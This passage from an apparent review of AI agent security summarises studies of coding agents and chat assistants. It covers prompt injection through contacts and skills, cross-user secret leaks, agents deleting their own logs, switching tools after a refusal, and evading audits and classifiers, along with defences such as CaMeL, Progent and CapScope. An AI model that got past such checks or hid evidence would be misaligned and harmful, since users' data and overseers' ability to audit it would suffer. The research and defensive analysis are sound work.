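Time was another trusted input. The researchers tested it because "system clock" was on the textbook list, but existing classifications of attacks on agents had no category for it. They gave agents a false date and asked them to decide whether to renew a security certificate or whether a ban on software changes had ended. When the date was in a note, the agents ignored it in all 30 runs and ran the `date` command to check. When a tool returned a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs without checking, although an agent with shell access could have run `date` again.

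### Subagents and stopped tasks

Under least privilege, a subagent would have only the permissions its job requires. The researchers tested whether a subagent could write outside the workspace in each permission mode of each product. In all 45 runs, the subagent could do so exactly when its parent could.

For Claude Code, this matches Anthropic's documentation, in which subagents inherit the parent's mode if it is bypass, auto or the mode that accepts edits. Anthropic adds that most built-in subagents have a restricted set of tools. However, a subagent with a shell can still do nearly anything its parent can.

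Users can't always rely on the documentation of an agent's permissions. *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a Claude feature that starts groups of subagents. According to the documentation, the subagents would always run in the mode that accepts edits, whatever mode the user had chosen, but PromptArmor found that they inherited the user's mode. Someone who had turned on bypass mode for the main session could have given it to every subagent without knowing.

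When a subagent finishes, the harness passes its report to the parent agent under a label that names the sender. The researchers had the subagent include a false label in its report. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the whole report in a data format that kept the false label separate from the real one. Codex CLI passed the report on unchanged, so the model couldn't tell the two labels apart. The researchers did not test whether the false label affected what the parent did next.

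Stopping a background task was unreliable in two of the products. When an agent asks for a long-running command, such as a test server, the harness may start a shell that then starts the server. If the task's number refers only to the shell, stopping the task can end the shell and leave the server running. In Claude Code, the stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process survived in all five runs. The agent then could not tell from the list that anything was still running.

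Gemini CLI's agent could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. Codex CLI stopped the right process every time by sending the same interrupt as Ctrl-C. The fix is to make the task's number refer to the process and everything it has started, and to confirm that they have all ended before reporting success.

### A secret in another program's memory

In all three products, a process started by the agent could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including any API keys. This is normal on Linux, where the kernel generally lets a process inspect others running under the same account.

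The researchers asked the model to read a secret this way. Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent masked the value each time before printing it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model rather than the harness, by which they mean that no harness blocked the access. But all three agents ran the same model, so something in Gemini CLI's instructions or tools probably caused the masking.

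Masking is still useful, since it keeps the key out of the output that the harness saves and sends to the model's provider. But it doesn't protect the key from a program the agent runs, because the kernel would let that program read it too.

### Classifiers that block when they fail

The researchers tested what the permission classifiers in Claude Code and Codex CLI do when the model behind them gives no usable answer. They simulated five failures: a garbled reply, an empty reply, a server error, a dropped connection and 100 seconds of silence. Both products blocked the action every time, which engineers call failing closed. Blocking took one to three minutes because both products retried first.

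The researchers also tested harmless actions, using gpt-6.1-sol as the classifier. Codex CLI's classifier approved all 30. Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it and rejected the other, an action on a test file, as "irreversible local destruction". The refusal message stated that the agent could try another tool, which is questionable advice because the harness applies different checks to different tools.

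These approval rates don't describe Anthropic's own classifier, which normally runs on a Claude model. The test also included no harmful actions, so it doesn't measure how many the classifiers would miss. Ji and colleagues' study is better evidence on that.

The classifiers in Claude Code and Codex CLI both read the text of the proposed action, which the agent writes. Codex CLI's classifier also reads tool results and the agent's explanation for the action. Codex CLI stores the classifier's verdict in a file that the agent can change. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive tool results or explanations, but it used 30,000 to 180,000 input tokens per action, compared with about 6,000 for Codex CLI's.

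### What the harness stopped and what the model avoided

Several of the reassuring results came from the model's behaviour and not from any protection. The clearest example involves two people, or a person and an agent, editing the same file. If the agent reads a settings file, the user changes it, and the agent then writes its own version back, the user's change disappears unless something compares the versions first.

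Only Claude Code's file tool made this comparison and blocked the write. In scripted runs, the other two products' file tools overwrote the newer version, and so did shell commands in all three. When the model was in control, the user's change survived in all 99 valid runs because the model reread the file or only added text to the end. Those runs alone could wrongly suggest that all three products protect the file.

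| Possible harm | Result | What prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| An action goes ahead after the classifier fails | Blocked in all 10 combinations | Harness |
| Claude Code's file tool overwrites a newer edit | Refused | Harness |
| The old session's permission mode returns on resuming | Did not return in any product | Harness |
| A subagent's false sender label passes as real | Prevented in Claude Code and Gemini CLI | Harness |
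| The agent overwrites a newer edit by another route | Did not happen when the model was in control | Model |
| Claude Code's agent reaches an internal host through the shell | Not attempted in 5 runs | Model |
| The agent acts on a false date in a note | 0 of 30 runs | Model |
| Gemini CLI's agent prints another program's secret | Masked in 5 of 5 runs | Model |

The harness results should hold whichever model the user chooses, at least until the product changes. The model results could change with a new model, a reworded system prompt or a hostile instruction in a file. None of the experiments tested whether hostile text could override the model's safe behavior, and the paper gives no attack success rates. Claude Code's agent did not try to reach the internal host in any of five runs, but by the same Wilson calculation the true rate of attempts could be as high as 43%, even without an attacker.

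## Four personal assistants observed from the kernel

The coding agents that Li and colleagues tested each take instructions from one programmer, who starts a session for a particular task. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, runs all day on its owner's computer and answers messages from anyone the owner allows. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar assistants. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot.

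### Assistants that take messages

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in November 2025, and by May 2026 it had more than 366,000 GitHub stars. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's central component, the gateway, which runs on the host and connects to chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. When a message arrives, the gateway combines it with the chat history, the installed skills and the permitted tools, then calls the model. The model can run programs on the host, much as a coding agent can.

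A family or team may share one assistant, and a message from any member can lead to a command that runs with the owner's permissions. Owners also install skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that teach the assistant a new job. Strangers write many of these skills. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an experiment that showed how easily an attacker could reach users through ClawHub, the public repository of OpenClaw skills.

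The assistant also runs scheduled jobs when nobody is watching, and it saves notes in memory files that influence its later answers. An approval prompt is of little use when nobody is there to answer it, and by default OpenClaw runs commands on the host without one. Its developers describe this as a deliberate choice for an assistant with a single trusted owner.

The other three assistants try to improve on this design. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite that runs tools in WebAssembly, a restricted environment where they can reach only the workspace and approved web addresses. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code so that people can review it. NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, puts an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container and filters its network traffic.

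### A model the attacker controls

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an ordinary user of a shared computer, who may fall for a phishing email or install a malicious program. The operating system should still protect itself and its other users when that happens. Similarly, they argue that the protections of the harness, which they call the runtime, must hold even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes, because they don't expect models to become reliably resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future.

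The researchers assume an attacker who can send the assistant messages or plant text in something it uses, such as a skill, a file or a website. The attacker knows the source code and default settings, which are public for all four products, but has no direct access to the host. They also assume that the assistant correctly identifies the sender of each message, so an attacker who writes to it is an approved contact, perhaps a curious colleague, and not a stranger posing as the owner. Eleven of the 16 attacks come from such a contact and five from a skill.

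*ClawLess* (2026), a security model for AI agents, makes the stronger assumption that an agent can carry out sophisticated attacks on any safeguard. Few of the attacks by Pirch and colleagues needed much sophistication. In most, somebody simply asked the assistant to do something it should have been unable to do.

### Why the researchers watched the kernel

Asking the assistant whether an attack worked is easy but unreliable, because in this threat model the attacker controls its answers. Even without an attacker, tools can report false results, as Li and colleagues found. Inspecting the disk afterwards is more reliable, but it misses files that the assistant changed and then restored, and it can't show what was sent over the network.

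Pirch and colleagues instead used eBPF, a Linux feature for attaching small programs to chosen points in the kernel, such as the system calls that open files. According to *ClawLess*, these programs add very little overhead and don't require changes to the kernel's source code. When a process writes a file or sends data, the attached program detects the event as it happens and can check it against a rule, such as a list of folders where writing is allowed. The check doesn't depend on which tool the model called or how the model described the action.

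*SafeClawBench*, which also treats these assistants as operating systems, criticises most existing benchmarks for looking only at the model's responses and tool calls. The kernel's record shows the effects of those calls.

The monitor initially attaches to one process, but an assistant starts many others. Containers are harder to follow because Docker's daemon starts them, so they don't descend from the assistant's process. The researchers extended the monitor to cover child processes and everything Docker did on the machine.

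Each assistant ran in its own virtual machine. Before every trial, the researchers restored a snapshot from just after installation, so that a memory file corrupted by one attack couldn't affect the next. They then started the assistant and the monitor, and either installed a malicious skill or sent messages through a chat service. The trial ended when the target event occurred or time ran out.

The kernel's record isn't enough to judge attacks between users. One process serves every user, so the record doesn't show whose question the process is answering when it opens a saved conversation. These attacks count as successful if the secret appears in the attacker's chat.

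### The 16 attacks

The researchers grouped the attacks by the operating-system protection that ought to stop them:

- **Tool interface.** Text in a file leads the assistant to run a command, or a skill downloads new code and runs it. The researchers call this group "hardware interface", because programs on an ordinary computer can reach the hardware only through the kernel's system calls.
- **Separation.** One user reads another's secret, changes it, or obtains a list of the assistant's other contacts. One skill reads another's private file, or overwrites the assistant's memory.
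- **Sandboxing.** A contact gets the assistant to change its own program code or its configuration, or to reveal its system prompt, its environment variables or a credential in the home folder.
- **Network filtering.** The assistant messages somebody who never wrote to it, or fetches an arbitrary web address.
- **Logging.** The assistant deletes part of its log, or an attack gets past its security audit.

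The table shows how many attacks in each group succeeded. An attack is inapplicable if the assistant lacks a feature that it depends on.

| Group | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 (1 inapplicable) | 2 | 2 |
| Separation (5) | 5 | 3 (2 inapplicable) | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network filtering (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
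| Logging (2) | 2 | 1 (1 inapplicable) | 0 (1 inapplicable) | 2 |
| **Succeeded** | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| **Failed** | 0 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| **Inapplicable** | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The same number of attacks succeeded against IronClaw and Nanobot. Nanobot withstood eight attacks, while IronClaw withstood five and avoided another four because it lacks the features they target. Leaving out a feature is a good defence, but only until a later version adds it.

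Nanobot had a clean result on sandboxing, but the researchers tested it on Linux with the sandbox turned on, as the project recommends. The sandbox is off by default and works only on Linux, so the result doesn't apply to someone who runs Nanobot on a Mac. OpenClaw also runs without a sandbox by default, and the researchers tested it that way.

Pirch and colleagues suggest that developers could improve security considerably by combining protections already present across the four products. Their results partly support this. Ten of the sixteen attacks were withstood by at least one assistant, so an assistant that combined the protections might stop those ten. No assistant withstood the other six: reading another user's secret, messaging an outsider, running code that a skill has downloaded, reading another skill's file, overwriting memory and getting past the audit. For four of these six,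 the only products that avoided the attack did so because they lacked the relevant feature.

### What NemoClaw's container stopped

NemoClaw runs the same OpenClaw that failed every test, but inside an outer sandbox, so the difference between their scores shows what the sandbox adds. The sandbox stopped five attacks by preventing the assistant from changing its own program code or configuration, reading the secret in its environment, finding the credential in the home folder, or fetching an arbitrary web address. OpenClaw can do its job without any of these actions, so NVIDIA could block them from outside with file permissions and network rules. The system prompt still leaked, which the researchers attribute to a minor mistake in the sandbox.

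The other ten successful attacks used functions OpenClaw does need. It has to read conversations, write to its memory, run skills and send messages, so the container must permit all of these. A network rule that allows Telegram, for example, doesn't restrict whom the assistant writes to, and NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* warns that the agent can then message any chat its token can reach. An outer sandbox protects the host from the assistant, as it does with coding agents, but it can't protect the assistant's users from one another when all their data is inside the sandbox.

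Some of the protection may also have weakened since the study, which used an adapted copy of version 0.0.19. NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026) describes OpenClaw's configuration folder as immutable, but in the documentation for version 0.0.34 the folder is writable by default so that the assistant can install skills and manage its own settings. The owner has to run a separate command to lock it. NVIDIA acknowledges that an agent could use this access to redirect its model requests to an attacker's server. The configuration attack that NemoClaw withstood might therefore succeed against the newer default.

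Network filtering has a similar exception. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes a "Personal" tier that lets any program in the sandbox connect to nearly any address on the two ports that websites use. Choosing this tier would remove the rule that blocked arbitrary web addresses in the study.

### Why one user could read another's messages

In the simplest attack, one person told the assistant a secret and another person asked for it. All four assistants handed it over.

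The kernel separates people's private files by account, but the assistants keep everybody's conversations where a single process can reach them. When a contact asks for somebody else's secret, the kernel allows the access because the assistant is opening its own files. The harness has the sender's identity, but none of the four products uses it to limit which files the resulting tool calls may open. That leaves the decision to the model, which is untrusted under the threat model, and makes the assistant a confused deputy with access to all its users' private messages.

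With OpenClaw's default settings, the attacker may not need a file. OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one shared session, so the model receives Alice's private messages along with Bob's question. The project's documentation warns about this and gives a setting that creates a separate session for each sender. Separate sessions prevent accidental mixing, but the transcripts stay on the same disk, where any process with access to the files can read them. A model with a file tool could therefore still open another sender's transcript.

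OpenClaw's developers don't claim to protect users from each other. They recommend a separate gateway for each person, or for each team whose members trust each other, ideally under a separate operating-system account or on a separate machine. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists the kinds of report the project normally closes without action, including those that assume hostile users on a shared gateway and those that show only prompt injection. Under these rules, the project would probably reject reports of most of the 16 attacks.

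This position is reasonable for an assistant with one user, and the recommended fix is sound because it lets the kernel enforce the separation. The position is less convincing as a defence of the default, because people add relatives and colleagues to a chat assistant without thinking of them as administrators of the computer. Someone may trust a brother with the shopping list but not with their medical appointments. Pirch and colleagues argue that a product should be secure without expert configuration, and the shared session is a good example of why.

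Separate gateways don't isolate one owner's skills from each other, and an owner may install twenty. OpenClaw tells owners to treat skill folders as trusted code. The researchers would rather have skills declare their permissions, as phone apps do, so that a weather skill couldn't open anybody's email. They also propose giving each tool call only the data it needs and each user a separate workspace. IronClaw has a coarse set of four permissions. Finer permissions would be harder to get right, because people want an assistant so that it can combine their calendar with their email.

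### Logs that the assistant can change

An investigator would also need the saved conversations after an attack, but an approved contact could get OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw to delete part of them. Someone who had just read another user's secret could, in the same chat, have the assistant remove the evidence.

As with the session records of coding agents, the cause is that the agent can write to its own log. Linux can mark a file as append-only, which lets programs add lines but not change or remove earlier ones. This helps only if the assistant's account can't remove the mark. Pirch and colleagues recommend letting only the trusted part of the harness write the log. They also recommend limiting who can read it, because a complete log of a shared assistant contains every user's private messages.

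The audit in OpenClaw failed for a similar reason to the weak command filters in Adversa AI's survey. It checked a skill's code for a dangerous function but recognised it in only one of several equivalent layouts. The paper's main text describes this attack as exploiting flaws in the audit, but the appendix describes it as deleting the audit's log, so it is unclear which method succeeded on OpenClaw and NemoClaw.

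### How much the scores depend on the test

The researchers ran each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once. An attack that works on 30% of attempts would have about a 66% chance of counting as a success. One success is enough to show that the harness has no dependable barrier, which is what the researchers wanted to know, but it is little guide to how often the attack works. The failures are weaker evidence, because by the Wilson calculation that Li and colleagues use, three failures in three trials are compatible with a true success rate as high as 56%.

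All the main results come from one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. The researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with two Gemini models and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Successful attacks on OpenClaw | Successful attacks on IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model makes a negligible difference to a substantial part of the attacks. That fits IronClaw well but understates the difference for OpenClaw, where GPT-5.5 cut the number of successful attacks by more than two thirds. The five that still succeeded may be an undercount, because the researchers had a limited budget and adapted their wording little to each model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on IronClaw, a simple prompt injection was enough to overcome a refusal. Three attacks, including the one that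 reads another user's secret, worked on OpenClaw with every model.

An attack can also fail without the harness stopping it. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 fetched the other user's secret and then masked it in its reply. The study counts this as a failed attack because the attacker never received the secret. But under the study's threat model, the protection failed once the model could read the secret, and only the model's decision to mask it kept it from the attacker.

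The scores are hard to compare with other work on these assistants. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, criticizes most evaluations for relying on scenarios the researchers constructed by hand. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran 205 tests on another assistant, KimiClaw, and reports a 62% success rate for attacks at the planning and reasoning stage. One successful attack got the assistant to download a container with attack tools, which may not cross any boundary between users or into the host. Even within the study by Pirch and colleagues, the totals are a rough guide to danger, because an attack that rewrites the assistant's program code counts the same as one that lists its contacts.

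## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases range from a wrong guess about a folder to a fault in software that the model never touched.

| Case | Agent's authority | Model's part | Check that failed | Attacker needed? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files deleted by mistake | The user's files, or a folder the user had granted | Acted on a false belief | None; every check allowed the command | No | Older copies beyond the agent's reach |
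| Command filters | The user's account | Obeyed hostile text | A filter that read the command before the shell rewrote it | Usually | Parsing that matches the shell's, plus a sandbox |
| Sandbox escapes | Writing in the workspace | Obeyed hostile text | A sandbox that left out programs acting on the agent's files or requests | Usually | Sandbox those programs too |
| Cowork's virtual machine | The connected folders | Little or none | The guest's kernel | Yes | Share only the connected folders |
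| Docker's stored keys | Use of keys it couldn't see | None | A proxy that ignored the approved destinations | Yes | Check the destination every time |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's account | Did more than the user asked | A classifier that lacked information and didn't see file edits | No | Check edits too, and add a sandbox |
| Three command-line agents | The user's account | Switched tools after a refusal | A path check in one tool but not in another | No | Limits on the whole process |
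| Four personal assistants | The owner's account and everybody's messages | Did what a contact or a skill asked | A harness that didn't limit access by sender | Yes | A separate account for each user |

A kernel failed to enforce its own rules only in Cowork's virtual machine. In the other cases, the agent or a program acting on its behalf already had the permission it used. Most of the failed checks relied on indirect evidence of what the action would do. A command filter read a command's text, Docker's proxy looked up a service's name, and Gemini CLI's path check depended on which tool the model called. A different spelling, destination or tool then produced the effect the check was meant to prevent. The deletion of the photographs is an exception because it didn't have to bypass any check.

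Cursor's hook engine, Docker's daemon and Docker's proxy were all confused deputies, and training the model would not fix them. A model that never obeyed hostile text and never misjudged a folder would not delete the photographs or follow an instruction hidden in a README. But the publisher of a Docker kit could still redirect a user's key, and a malicious package could still escape from Cowork's virtual machine. A perfect sandbox would stop the package from escaping, but if the model were as fallible as today's, the agent could still delete the photographs in the folder it has to tidy, and one contact could still get an assistant to reveal another's messages.

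### Five defences against Anderson's requirements

Anderson required an access check to run on every access, to resist tampering, and to be small enough to verify. Li and colleagues grade eleven defences against these three requirements. They don't grade permission classifiers, so that row of the table is based on the experiments with auto mode and the three command-line agents.

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
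|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | No | No | No |
| Trained resistance to injection | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks on tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Permission classifier (not in the audit) | No | Partly | No |
| Host sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The low grades for prompt rules are hard to dispute, but the grade for trained resistance is less clear. One form, the instruction hierarchy, trains a model to give the developer's and user's instructions more weight than text from tools. According to the paper's text, this training fails all three requirements, but the paper's table gives it partial credit for the first. Partial credit seems fair because training affects every step the model takes, though nobody can guarantee that it will work on the next input.

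Training can also reduce overreach. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to complete tasks using only the authority each task required. Actions beyond that authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79% on tasks the model had not trained on. The result comes from one selected training run, and Tu and Tu say this training doesn't replace permission checks or a sandbox.

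The grades for hooks are too generous. A hook can inspect every tool call, but one call, such as `npm test`, may start a long chain of programs. *ParseGap* (2026) found that all eight coding agents it examined pass approved command text to a system shell. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this gap by having agents break a project's rules directly, through a script, or through a harmless-looking file that did the forbidden thing when it ran. Checks on tool calls dealt with almost none of the violations hidden in such files. Hooks are also tamper-proof only if the agent can't edit their settings, and in Cursor it could.

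Li and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a check outside the model prevents bypass only on the path it covers, as their experiment with Gemini CLI shows. The full mark makes sense for tool calls, but Anderson's requirement covered access to files and other resources.

A permission classifier performs poorly as a security check because Claude Code does not run it on ordinary file edits, the commands it evaluates are written by the agent it is meant to check, and nobody can verify a neural network in advance. But unlike a kernel, it can compare an action with the user's request.

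The sandbox's full marks are the hardest to reconcile with the cases. A sandbox checks every access by the processes inside it, but Pillar's researchers got programs outside it to act for the agent. It resists tampering only if the agent can't influence its configuration, and Codex CLI once based its writable area on a folder that the model chose. The verification grade, according to a note to the audit, depends on whether somebody can check the policy in advance. Anderson applied the same test to the mechanism that enforces the policy. A sandbox's rules may fit on a page, but the Linux kernel that enforces them is too large to verify, and a bug in it compromised Cowork's guest.

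The audit's grades are easier to defend because they apply to mechanisms rather than whole products, and its examples are containers, gVisor and small virtual machines, which isolate a program better than a Seatbelt profile does. But Cowork also used a virtual machine, and the host shared its entire disk with it. For the sandboxes in these cases, fairer grades would be "yes" for the processes inside, "yes" if the agent can't affect the settings, and "partly" for verification. Those grades would still be the best of the five, because a sandbox also limits whatever a shell command starts.

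### Why security principles don't carry over easily

If checks outside the model work best, developers might simply copy them from operating systems. Christodorescu and colleagues describe four obstacles.

**The trusted computing base is probabilistic.** Processors can mark memory as data and then refuse to run anything stored there as a program. Defences against memory attacks rely on this mark because it works every time. Christodorescu and colleagues ask whether anyone could build such a defence on a mark that only usually worked. A developer who trains a model never to do something faces the same problem, because the training only usually works.

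They suggest correcting the model with reliable information from elsewhere. Their example, SkillFence, uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's misunderstandings. A file agent could similarly use `rmdir`, which has the operating system check whether a folder is empty. Outside checks may also be needed because of the model's own conduct. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents it was testing in July had reached outside systems, so a harness may have to treat a capable model as untrusted even when nobody is attacking it.

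**The right policy changes with each task.** *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub. One common kind of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. A token limited to reading one repository would have stopped the attack under discussion. But the user's next task was to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository.

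*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that companies give people permissions by job because nobody could reissue them for every task, whereas software can compute an agent's permissions from the text of its task. This solves the problem of speed, but the text often lacks the necessary information. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 popular projects and found 1,127 rules that software could check against an agent's actions or files. Of these, 26.4% were complete as written, 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current request.

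**No layer is clearly the right place to check whether an action is allowed.** On a phone, an app asks the system for the camera, and a rule about cameras can apply at that point. A browser agent might act only by moving a pointer and clicking, and a rule about clicks would be meaningless. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, therefore checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, which show what a click would do.

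A shell has a similar problem, since a command's text doesn't show all its effects and its purpose is never passed to the kernel. The harness may not track those effects either. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes one whose shell tool doesn't record which files a command has changed, and the model is advised to check with Git afterwards.

**Agents legitimately receive some instructions while they work.** Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with programs that load new code while running. Web browsers do this constantly, but they restrict which scripts a page may load and which data those scripts can read. Browsers can also check that a script hasn't changed since the page's developer approved it, a protection that Docker's kits lacked.

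These restrictions work because a script comes from a known address and the owner of the page decides whether to include it. An agent usually can't trace an instruction this way, and the user can't list every useful document beforehand. Android discourages apps from loading new code. Banning the equivalent in agents would make them much less useful, because people expect them to work out details that the request leaves open.

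### An example: "free some disk space"

Suppose a user types "free some disk space". The agent measures the folders and finds downloaded packages, old build output, videos, a full trash folder and the storage of a database that isn't running. Before it starts, an administrator could have the kernel enforce these rules:

- The agent may not delete anything outside the user's home folder.
- It may not delete or overwrite anything in certain folders, such as photographs, documents and Git histories.
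- It may not connect to the network.

Zheng and colleagues include a rule of this kind from a real project. It blocks every deletion in a data folder because the folder gives direct access to files in cloud storage, so deleting a file there would delete the original. The rule applies whatever command the agent uses and whatever it believes about the folder.

But the agent has to delete something, so the kernel must still allow deletions in other places. Any of these could be a serious mistake:

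- a video in the downloads folder that exists nowhere else
- the results of a week's calculation, which a program saved in a folder called `cache`
- an old package that its publisher has since withdrawn
- a file in the trash that the user meant to restore
- the database's storage, if somebody had only switched the database off for the weekend

The kernel can apply rules based on a file's path, owner, size and date, but these don't show whether another copy exists or whether the user still wants the file. The user could mark a few folders as disposable, but then the agent could do little more than empty folders the user already knew about.

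Agent designers have run into this limit. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) used Landlock to confine commands to one writable folder. It also added a filter against recursive deletion, which would still be destructive inside that folder. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a model writes file, network and command rules from the task alone and can queue file deletions for the user's approval. That would suit this request if the user got one list with each item's size and date instead of forty separate prompts.

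Undo helps less here than in most tasks, because a snapshot that keeps the deleted files also keeps using their disk space. The space is freed only when somebody discards the old copies, and the user has to notice any mistake before then.

### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

Some researchers have tried to derive an agent's permissions from its task or track where its data came from. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does both. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the material the agent will read, and writes the whole plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages and returns values to that program, but can't call tools.

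Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to the latest email with "I'm on my way". The planner writes a program that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for the sender's address, and sends the fixed reply. An instruction in the email can't change the reply or add a step. It might change the address the quarantined model returns, but CaMeL handles that separately by tagging each value with its source, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains. The address is still tagged "untrusted" when the program tries to send the message, so a policy can block the message or require approval.

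*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL's tracking can miss a dependency when untrusted data determines which branch of the program runs, and that repeated retries can leak information. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that the tags also disappear once a value enters a model's conversation, and that plans must use a restricted form of Python in which they can't define their own functions.

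Planning without seeing the data can require longer programs and reduce performance when the next step depends on that data. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical interface. The planner has to prepare for every screen that might appear, so its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for simulated office tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without this protection.

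An attacker still couldn't add an action to the plan, but could influence which branch the agent took. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, so the agent followed its prepared steps for closing such notices and clicked on the advertisement. Foerster and colleagues had left out CaMeL's data policies, which are hard to write for clicks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a later design that completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for Foerster and colleagues' design.

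CaMeL doesn't solve the problem of an unrestricted shell. It is designed for tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email", and its checks can't track what a command does after it starts. A task like "run the tests and fix what fails" is also awkward to plan in advance, since the repair depends on the failure. The quarantined model could write the repair, but that code would be tagged as untrusted, and the next test run would execute it.

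### Progent and permissions that mostly shrink

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent plan as it goes but limits its tool calls. A model uses the user's request to write a policy, which is a list of allowed tools and arguments. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy has to be expanded. Another email the agent reads contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also require expanding the policy.

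Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If there is no such call, the agent's permissions have stayed the same or shrunk. If there is one, the update is an expansion, and the harness accepts it, refuses it or asks the user, depending on the user's setting. Only 6% of updates in the tests were expansions, so asking each time would not have caused many interruptions.

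Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers had set Progent to accept every policy expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the main results show how well the model wrote policies and provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

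*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a hostile tool result might cause an update that loosens the limits. The solver's check prevents this only if someone rejects the bad expansions.

When an agent has a shell, Progent has much the same weakness as a command filter, because its rules would apply to text that the shell then reinterprets. Neither benchmark result shows how Progent would handle this problem.

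### CapScope and separate permissions for each subagent

CapScope, described in *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026), limits the permissions of a coding agent with a shell. A model predicts which permissions the task needs from the user's request and the names of the project's files. It doesn't read the files' contents, which might include hostile text. The harness then fixes these permissions as an upper limit for the whole task and gives each subagent a smaller set.

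Suppose one subagent runs the tests and another edits the code. The test output contains a false notice that a signing key has changed and that the source code should use a new one, which belongs to an attacker. The subagent that reads the notice isn't allowed to write files, so it can't make the change even if it tries.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with hostile text in five kinds of place.

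| Permissions | Attacks that worked | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the account allows | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list was almost useless because the attacks involved ordinary project work, such as editing a file. A single policy for the whole task helped less than one might expect, because the repair requires permission to edit the source code and the subagent that reads the hostile text then has that permission too. Most of the improvement came with CapScope's separate permissions. The model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, so much of the low figure is due to the harness rather than the model's judgement.

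CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agent. In two of its failures, the prediction had left out permission to edit the code. CapScope also took more than twice as long on average, partly because the model kept retrying actions that the harness had refused. All the runs used one inexpensive model, and permissions would probably be harder to predict for larger jobs. If the task were "free some disk space", file names alone would be a poor guide to which files could be deleted.

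CapScope splits commands into words, checks each part of a compound command and refuses nested commands. But a permitted test runner executes whatever code the project contains, and permitted search commands can read files elsewhere on the disk. Bouras and colleagues leave both problems to a sandbox.

### ActPlane and labels in the kernel

ActPlane tracks data below the level of tool calls. When a process reads a project's secret settings, the kernel attaches a label to that process. The label passes to any program the process starts, any file it writes and any process that reads the file. If a labelled process tries to connect to the network, a rule can block the connection, even if the data went through several scripts first.

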